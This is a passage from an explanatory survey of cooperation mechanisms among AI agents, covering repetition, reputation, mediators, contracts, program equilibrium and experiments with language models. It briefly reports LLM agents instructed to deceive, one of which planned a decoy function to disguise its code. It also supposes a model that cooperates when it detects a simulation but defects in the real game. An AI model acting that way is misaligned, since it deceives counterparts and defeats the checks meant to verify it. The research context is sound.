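Tewolde and colleagues doubt that making agents prosocial is enough. Someone has to instruct a model to be prosocial or train it on moral choices, and not every user or developer will. Prosocial agents are also at a competitive disadvantage, because they earn less than defectors in a one-off dilemma. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) note in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a designer can choose a self-driving car's rewards but not those of the people who use it. An agent that acts for someone may also be right to put that person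 first. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that nobody wants an agent with their banking details to accept a bad deal because the other side asked politely.

Tewolde and colleagues count a change to the rules as a cooperation mechanism only if it lets players still act as they could in the original game, adds no outside payoffs, and makes better outcomes possible in equilibrium. Several familiar arrangements fail the last condition in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting remains the dominant choice even if the players can talk beforehand, one of them can commit to a move in advance, or a third party can recommend moves.

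### Repetition

Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability δ of another round with the same partner. If both players use grim trigger, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever, each expects a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2. When δ = 1/2, the game lasts only two rounds on average.

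The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in that round, because no punishment could follow. Neither could then credibly threaten to punish defection in the round before, so both would defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which strategies for the repeated dilemma played each other. Tit-for-tat became famous for its success in them, and one lesson Axelrod drew was never to defect first. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, but not a subgame perfect one. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response at every point the game could reach, so players make only threats they would want to carry out. A tit-for-tat player who retaliates against another sets off a cycle in which they take turns exploiting each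 other. If δ is 0.8, the retaliator can expect 3/(1 − δ²), or about 8.3. Forgiving the defection would bring 2/(1 − δ), or 10, so a selfish player would not retaliate. Grim trigger avoids this problem, because defecting is the best response to a partner who will defect forever.

Repetition can support many other outcomes. The folk theorems show that players who are patient enough can sustain almost any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, because a player can always get at least that much by defecting. The players can therefore sustain mutual cooperation, but they can also sustain an arrangement in which Column always cooperates and Row defects every third round, which gives Row an average of 2.33 and Column 1.33. The theorems do not determine which equilibrium the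 players will choose.

Some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld also worry that cooperation through repetition is brittle. They describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network, so that other players can punish it too. As conditions in the model changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from everyone to no one.

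### Reputation

When partners change every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again. Other players can punish the defector instead, if they know what happened. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity.

Suppose each new partner knows a defector's record with probability q, and defects if they know it. A player who always defects then gets 1 from informed partners and 3 from the others. Cooperating is at least as good as always defecting only if qδ ≥ 1/2. If δ is 0.8, at least 62.5 percent of partners must know the record. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) likewise finds that missing information severely hinders cooperation because it makes free-riders harder to identify.

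Players also need a reason to punish defectors. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, cooperating earns a good reputation and defecting earns a bad one. A player who meets a known defector gains 1 by defecting, but then has a bad reputation and loses about 1 in every later round. If δ is above 1/2, the player does better by cooperating with the defector. But if everyone does this, nobody punishes defectors. Game theorists call players who always cooperate second-order free-riders, because they leave punishment, and the losses it brings, to others.

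The usual solution is to judge a defection by the reputation of the player it harmed. Under such a norm, a player who defects against someone with a bad reputation keeps their own good reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls this "justified punishment". Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight stable norms, known as the "leading eight", that keep defectors from taking over. These norms need more information, because judging a past action requires knowing the other player's reputation at the time, which depends on that player's own past partners.

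In a group, one action can affect members with good and bad reputations alike. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) shows that all the evolutionarily stable ways of sustaining cooperation in such groups involve helping if everyone has a good reputation and stopping if even one member does not. The paper also finds that current language models are too lenient to judge reputation reliably, since they are slow to endorse punishment when free-riding first appears.

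### Mediators

A mediator can make cooperation possible even if the players meet only once. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable party that offers to play on an agent's behalf and follows a rule fixed in advance. Agents can decline the offer and play for themselves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. The payoffs are then:

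| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Column does, delegating gives Row at least as much as any other choice, and it gives Row more than defecting if Column also delegates. Ivanov and colleagues cite a more general result by Monderer and Tennenholtz that in every symmetric game, some mediator can achieve the highest total payoff in equilibrium.

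In more complex games, nobody may know in advance which rule the mediator should follow. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained a mediator by reinforcement learning alongside the agents. When they trained it only to maximise total payoff, agents sometimes refused to delegate.

For example, suppose three agents each have 1 unit to keep or put into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all three. If all three delegate and the mediator contributes for them, each gets 2. If one leaves, each unit the mediator contributes still returns 4/3 to the remaining pair, so a mediator that maximises their total payoff keeps contributing. The agent that left then has its own unit plus 4/3 from the pot, or about 2.33, more than the 2 it would get by staying. The mediator can remove this incentive by contributing less, or nothing, when someone leaves, even though this hurts the remaining pair. To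 address such problems, Ivanov and colleagues added constraints to the mediator's training that reward agents for staying. They also found that the mediator could achieve more when agents had to delegate for several steps at a time.

### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose Row and Column agree that anyone who defects will pay the other 1.5:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
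|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating now gives each player 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant, because defecting gains a player exactly 1 before the payment. If both cooperate, nobody pays.

How players arrive at a contract can affect whether the outcome is efficient. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, expect people who can bargain freely and make binding deals to reach an efficient outcome. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that this can fail when each player makes binding promises without the other's consent. In one example, two players decide whether to contribute to a public good. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets −1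 and the other gets 4.

Each player could promise to pay the other for contributing, but Row can do better by promising Column 1.1 if Column contributes alone and a very large sum if Row itself contributes. The second promise makes it clear that Row will not contribute. Column then gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 by refusing, so it contributes, and Row gets 2.9 instead of the 2 it would get if both contributed. With the payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma, the same promises would earn Row only 1.9, so they aren't always profitable.

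Promises made in small steps can prevent this kind of manipulation. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses a game in which two players each choose A or B. Each gets 0 if both choose A, and −2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, Row gets 10 and Column gets −3. Row can make B a best response for Column by promising it just 1, but Column would then get −2, less than the 0 it gets when both choose A.

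Geffner and colleagues propose a protocol in which players make binding promises of at most 1 per round, and either player can end the process. Row promises another 1 in each of six rounds, after which both choose B and get 4 and 3. If Row stops early, they both choose A and get 0. Because of the cap, no single round of promises can stop mutual A from being an equilibrium, so the players can always fall back on it. Geffner and colleagues prove that, except in some degenerate cases, this protocol can reach any division of the highest total payoff that every player strictly prefers to an original equilibrium. They compare it to disarmament, where each side gives up weapons gradually so that it is never too exposed.

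A simpler safeguard is to require everyone's consent. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) let one agent propose a contract that the others can accept or reject. With a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises the total payoff. But the proposer can keep most of the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, Column gets 1 without a contract and should accept any offer that leaves it with more. Row can therefore amend the contract above so that Column also pays it a fee of 0.9. Both players cooperate, but Row gets 2.9 and Column gets 1.1.

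Haupt and colleagues also tested contracts with learning agents in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Ivanov and colleagues point out that an earlier version of this work was limited because the researchers had decided in advance what would trigger a payment, and the agents learned only how much to pay.

### What the mechanisms have in common

Tewolde and colleagues unify these results in one theorem. If an equilibrium of a game is worse for every player than some other outcome, mediation and contracts can each achieve that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. If another round is likely enough, repetition can do the same, and so can reputation with full information about past partners.

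The proof uses a version of grim trigger for each mechanism. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome, but returns to the old equilibrium if someone deviates or if the group does not adopt the right mediator or contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, the old equilibrium is mutual defection and the better outcome is mutual cooperation.

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but bad equilibria remain. If everyone else defects in every round, a player can only lose by cooperating. A player who is the only one to delegate gets a payoff of 1, the same as from defecting, and accepting a contract has no effect if the other player rejects it. Unconditional defection by everyone is therefore still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, at least when a contract needs everyone's approval and no single agent controls the proposal.

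### The CoopEval experiment

Tewolde and colleagues used CoopEval to see whether language models find the better equilibria. They tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the others from 2025, so none is a current frontier model. They told every model to maximise its own points. They also left out the games' names and gave the moves neutral labels, which made it harder for the models to rely on memorised answers.

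The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In the three-player public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute to a shared pot. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each gain by undercutting the other's price. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

In repetition and reputation, the models saw the last three rounds, and δ was 0.8. One version of reputation showed only the partner's past games, while the other also showed how the partner's past partners had behaved. For mediation and contracts, each model wrote a proposal, and the players then voted on which one to use.

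Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though less often in the public goods game. In the table below, 0 percent means the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent means the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened when better-performing models became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better performers spread |
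|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Repetition worked well when there were two players and two moves. It achieved 77 percent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma, close to the results for mediation and contracts. In the public goods game it achieved only 33 percent, while contracts achieved 88 percent. The figures for individual games are less certain than the averages because each combination of models played only three times.

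Reputation did worst, and more information made the results worse. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, most of the models often defected in the first round, before anyone had a reputation. Models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation brought little reward. In contrast, an earlier experiment suggests that people give more under indirect than direct reciprocity. The models were quick to defect as players, although language models may be too forgiving when they judge reputations.

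Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Contracts left less room for such mistakes because cooperating is the better move once a good contract is in force. Even with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 in the public goods game, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

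### Competition between models

People may switch to whichever model earns them the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that do well become more common. If xᵢ is model i's share of the population and fᵢ is its average payoff against the current mix, its share at the next step is

xᵢ exp(ηfᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(ηfⱼ),

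where η sets the speed of change. They set η to 0.1, started with equal shares and ran 1,000 steps.

If half the population always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, half always defects, and no mechanism changes the rules, cooperators earn an average of 1 and defectors 2. The gap stays at 1 whatever the mix, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows by about 10.5 percent per step. After 50 steps, fewer than 1 percent of the population cooperate.

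Suppose the mediator is available, and half the players delegate to it while the other half defect. Delegators average 1.5, because they get 2 from each other and 1 from defectors. Defectors get 1 from everyone. Competition therefore spreads delegation and raises the average payoff towards 2, whereas in the original game it destroys cooperation.

Cooperation rose in the last column of the table because models that used the mechanisms badly, or profited from others' mistakes, lost ground. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen fell from second-best performer to second-worst as the population changed. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this analysis for reputation, because its results cannot be split into separate match-ups between models.

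The simulation only changes how common the six configurations are. The models don't learn, and no new model designed to exploit the mechanism is introduced. The simulation is good evidence that these mechanisms reward cooperation among existing models, but weaker evidence that they would withstand deliberate attack. Tewolde and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### What the mechanisms need in practice

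In CoopEval, the software carries out every contract and always knows who defected. Outside a simulation, someone such as a court or platform has to do both. If it sometimes fails to collect the payment of 1.5, cooperation remains dominant only if it collects more than two-thirds of the time. If it always collects but misjudges a player's move with probability e, defecting raises the player's expected payment by 1.5(1 − 2e), so e must be below 1/6. A larger payment allows for more mistakes, but then a cooperator misjudged as a defector may owe more than it can pay.

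Some actions are also hard to observe. In the service example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two agents each gain by choosing a slightly lower quality than the other. A customer sees only the quality of the whole service and cannot tell which agent caused the problem. A contract would need a way to measure each agent's part. The theorem by Haupt and colleagues applies only when others can detect deviations.

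A contract also requires something that both players value and can transfer. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an item with sentimental value may be worth much less to anyone other than its owner. Mediators don't require such payments, but the players have to trust them to make their decisions. Repeated play requires no enforcer or payment, but the players must be likely enough to play each other again.

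Finally, a contract helps only if someone writes a good one. In CoopEval, 94 percent of the models' contract proposals for the public goods game would have made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. In the trust game, where the two players have different roles, the rate was 83 percent for Claude and between 50 and 67 percent for every other model. One good proposal was often enough, because the players could vote for it.

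Wyse and colleagues tested contracts that agents negotiate for themselves. Two language models cross a board of red and blue squares, and each needs chips of the other's colour to enter some squares. They can promise each other chips for later moves, but without a contract they can break these promises. In one version of the contract, a separate model turns their agreement into code that transfers the chips automatically, and a player who doesn't have the chips it owes loses all its points. In another, the agreement stays in ordinary language and the separate model decides at each turn whether the agreement covers the proposed move. A third version lets the players share points at the end, so that a player who needs help can compensate one who does not.

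Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve on ordinary trading. Without contracts, the models did poorly when only one player needed the other's help. Each model played only with a copy of itself, so the experiment does not show how well different models would negotiate.

Wyse and colleagues also argue that promises between AI agents are especially weak, because an agent that anyone can start or stop may have no lasting reputation to protect. This makes outside enforcement more important, unless the agents can read each other's source code and use it as a commitment.

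## Programs that read and reason about each other

Contracts and mediators depend on an outsider the agents trust. Tennenholtz, Critch and Oesterheld study a form of commitment that comes from the agents' own code. If each agent can read the other's code and see that it rewards cooperation, cooperating can be an equilibrium even when the agents meet only once.

### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move, and the players get the usual payoffs for the two moves. If Row submits program p and Column submits program q, Row's payoff is

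u(p(q), q(p)),

where p(q) is the move p makes after reading q, and u gives Row's payoffs in the original game. In 2004 Tennenholtz gave the name "program equilibrium" to a Nash equilibrium of this game.

The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits a different program instead, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium.

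Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, much like the one for repeated games. Programs that compare code can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the other could hold it to. For example, Column could always cooperate while Row cooperates 60 percent of the time, which gives Row 2.4 and Column 1.2. Column accepts this because Row's program defects if Column submits any other program. As in repeated games, the theorem doesn't determine how to divide the gains. One response is safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents play without leaving any of them worse off.

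CliqueBot is also fragile. If two programmers write the same program except for one space, their programs will defect against each other. In Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld says that agreeing on exact code is even harder when the programs do more than play one game, or when people write them at different times. Looser comparisons of text are easier to exploit. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

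### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Their program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express statements about computer programs.

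FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the axioms prove only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is less obvious. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that both proof searches should fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95 percent wrongly guessed that the programs would defect.

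The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Write □C for "there is a proof of C". The theorem states that

if the axioms prove □C → C, then they prove C.

In words, if one can prove that a proof of C would make C true, then one can prove C itself. To see how this applies, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument by Barasz and colleagues then has five steps:

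1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. If A and B both have proofs, then both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Critch and colleagues explain the last step with a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, the agents will cooperate." If Ψ had a proof, the agents could check it, combine it with what Ψ says, and so prove that they will cooperate. Such a proof makes them cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, the agents cooperate, which is what Ψ says. This argument is therefore a proof of Ψ, and so the agents do cooperate.

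The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code. The programmers can use different languages and even somewhat different axioms. Two FairBots are also in equilibrium, since a player who switches to a program that defects gets 1 instead of 2.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although FairBot could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

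Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires an extra axiom. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if the axioms of arithmetic contradicted each other, they would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot must therefore assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot itself prove. With this axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

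The payoffs to the program on the left are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, with the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, so it formally counts as "cooperating", yet nobody thinks they owe it cooperation in return. Many things behave like CooperateBot because they don't respond to what anyone does.

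Oesterheld is less sure that defecting against CooperateBot is right when a strategic opponent chose the program. Suppose the opponent submits CooperateBot a third of the time, and otherwise submits a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. PrudentBot gets 3 against the first program and 1 against the second, an average of 1.67, while FairBot gets 2 against both. So whether PrudentBot does better than FairBot depends on the opponent. No program is best against every opponent, because someone can always write a program that punishes that one specifically.

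### Limits on the search

The FairBot of 2014 could search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for programs that give up after a certain length. Let □ₙ C mean that C has a proof of at most n characters, and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Under mild conditions on the proof system, if the axioms prove that

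□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

and f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k, then they also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

If p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with a limit of k characters cooperate, the condition holds with f(k) = k. The two FairBots therefore cooperate once k is large enough. Critch also proved that the two programs can have different limits and code, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

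Even with the theorem, a program that searches for a proof by going through every possible text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, so a program could try the known proof of cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. In 2022 they left open how much two programs could differ before this shortcut stopped working.

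### Nice programs that defect

Critch and colleagues also studied a program that seems friendlier than FairBot. It cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. It defects only against programs that really do defect, so it never exploits another program, but two copies of it defect against each other.

The proof is the same as for FairBot, with the moves swapped. A proof that both programs will defect would make both defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it. The argument works for either move, so the outcome depends on which one the programs try to prove.

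With a very low limit on proof length, the same program makes a different mistake. If it can search only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. A limit of a billion characters would be more than enough to find a proof.

Programs that reason about "if" statements can also behave surprisingly. One cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's cooperation. Two copies of it cooperate rather than wait for each other, and it also cooperates with FairBot. Another program tries to avoid exploitation by defecting if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's defection, but two copies of it defect against each other. Critch and colleagues could not work out the result for some pairs. They conjectured, but did not prove, that FairBot exploits the program that gives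 others the benefit of the doubt.

Critch and colleagues suggest that their results may apply to human institutions, which can read each other's laws and bylaws. Two organisations might cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, in which case greater openness could end their cooperation. Critch and colleagues advise such organisations to adopt a FairBot-like policy before they open up. This is an analogy, since institutions do not follow their rules as exactly as programs do, and Barasz and colleagues warn that their own theorems would not be easy to apply to governments or companies.

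### Simulation instead of proof

A program can also simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's move, but two programs that do this could simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this loop by having the program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

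When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of ending the chain by cooperating. Each run further up the chain then copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with the move that ends the chain as the first round.

Suppose Row's program cooperates with probability y, and Column has submitted Oesterheld's program. Column then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)y, and Row's expected payoff is

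1 − y + 2(ε + (1 − ε)y) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)y.

A constant defector has y = 0 and gets 1 + 2ε, while a constant cooperator gets 2, so the cooperator does better when ε is below 1/2.

A smaller ε gives defectors less but makes the chain of simulations longer. When ε is 0.01, a defector gets 1.02, and two of Oesterheld's programs need 99 simulations on average. When ε is 0.1, a defector gets 1.2, and the programs need an average of 9. Oesterheld told Filan that software could avoid most of this work by recognising the pattern and calculating the result directly.

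*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs that use simulation can cooperate with programs that use proofs. One proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. This is easy to prove about Oesterheld's simulation-based program, which cooperates either by chance or by copying its simulated opponent. Such compatibility matters because separate developers are unlikely to settle on one method.

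Simulation is harder with three or more players. A program that simulates two others starts nearly two new simulations for each one it runs, so the process may never end. Simulating one of the others at random does not always work either. If Row sees Column defect in a simulation, Column may only be punishing a third player, so Row cannot tell whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game to simulate, and each program can see the whole history of those rounds. With shared random numbers, the programs can sustain any outcome that is strictly better for every player than the worst the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation without shared random numbers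 cannot sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### Language models as programmers

Until recently, nearly all work on program games was theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models read and write the programs. They first tested reading on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public software library. A model saw a strategy's code and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. To check that models were not just recognising famous names, the researchers removed comments and class names in one version and scrambled every name in another.

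| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Every model except o4-mini, which reasons by default, was told to think step by step. These models are now old, so current ones may well do better. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

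Such accuracy might be enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players submit programs that cooperate when they judge the other to be a cooperator, and each judgement is wrong 15 percent of the time. Each player then gets 1.85 on average, while a player who switches to always defecting gets 1.3. But this assumes that mistakes are random, and an opponent could choose a program that readers are especially likely to misjudge. The test was also easier than the real problem, because it only required predicting how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, not how it treats another program that is reading it.

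In the next experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other. Each agent first described a strategy in words and then turned it into Python code. The programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game and could read each other's code as they played. The agents then saw the results and the opponent's code, and wrote new programs. They repeated this cycle ten times in each of ten runs. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped.

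GPT-4o classified the programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that often wrote code meant to mislead. All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents, but the cooperative agents' losses were moderate.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always chased coins by the same simple rule. It planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply, and to disguise it with a decoy function and a comment calling it a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program included neither. Its function names were bland, but anyone who followed the main loop could see that it predicted the opponent's next step.

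The experiment is stronger evidence about programming than about program equilibrium. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first of the ten matches and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat. Because each match lasted ten rounds, ordinary reciprocity could explain much of the cooperation. A one-round game would have been a better test of whether reading code builds trust.

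### When the agent is a neural network

The main objection to this approach is that advanced AI agents are not short programs with readable rules. A large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. Without a proof, FairBot would defect, even if the network was going to cooperate.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorems may not depend on formal proof specifically. The theorems require agents that can derive beliefs from other beliefs, and can represent those derivations and the resources they use. A version also holds for programs whose behaviour is uncertain. If two programs each cooperate with probability q once they can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 80 percent when q is 0.9. But this version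 still requires a proof about probabilities. Filan and Oesterheld both treat the proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, and Filan says he does not know whether Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

Simulation is a more direct answer, since a player can run a network without understanding it. But the player needs the network itself, its instructions and anything else that affects its decision, and companies often keep their networks secret. The network must also act the same way in the simulation as in the real game. In the theory this is automatic, because a simulated program receives the same input as a real one. But a language model that noticed signs of a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

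Agents could also use their similarity as a reason to cooperate. The writer Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational players who know they think alike should cooperate, because each can expect the other to reach the same decision. This argument is hard to apply to people, but it could apply to copies of one language model, which may often interact. Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and others have extended it to agents that have only partial information about how similar they are. Such agents could cooperate without the exact match that CliqueBot requires.

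Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried a version of this with DeepSeek-V3. Two agents separately wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, without agreeing on any code. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves over ten runs of 20 rounds, and in 305 of 306 cases after both had cooperated in the previous round. But the programs could also see the history of play, and the instructions suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit-for-tat, so similarity may have contributed little. A loose test of similarity is also easy to fool, because changing a single word can turn a cooperator into a defector.

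The most practical reply may be to let a network hand its decision to a simple program that others can read, as the agents in these experiments did. Other players then need to understand only the program. But they must be sure that it will run and that the network cannot override it. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial parts of their set-up. In practice a trusted platform might have to run both programs, which would bring back the third party that reading code was meant to replace.

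A short program must also be able to handle the task. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated competition among their three types of agent, both the cooperative and the deceptive agents could persist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score replaced both. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that tit-for-tat is easy to code, while cooperating in the Coin Game takes reasoning about space and time that is harder to code.

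## Can preferences be inferred from behaviour, and are they the right target?

In the soup example, the assistant had to assume how reliably people choose what serves their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an assistant cannot learn this just by watching people, however long it watches.

### One behaviour, many explanations

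Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. Any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π explains the person's behaviour. The observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation cannot rule out any of these pairs.

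Three explanations fit any behaviour:

- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the action with the highest reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.
- The person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.

Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, given a suitable planner. So whatever an assistant does, it does badly under some reward function that is consistent with everything it has seen. Under that reward function, its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

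Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But all three explanations above are close to that minimum, since each takes only a few more lines of code than the policy. Simplicity also cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite, because one can reverse the sign of the person's true reward, have the planner reverse it back, and get an explanation of the same behaviour that is about as simple.

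Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than these three, because it would have to describe each bias in detail, such as how far the last digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for chocolate or wine. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity counts against the correct explanation. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of code halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits would make it about a million times less likely. The main argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the method fails even if the explanations are equally complex.

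People infer each other's goals and often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and they argue that a machine will need some too.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

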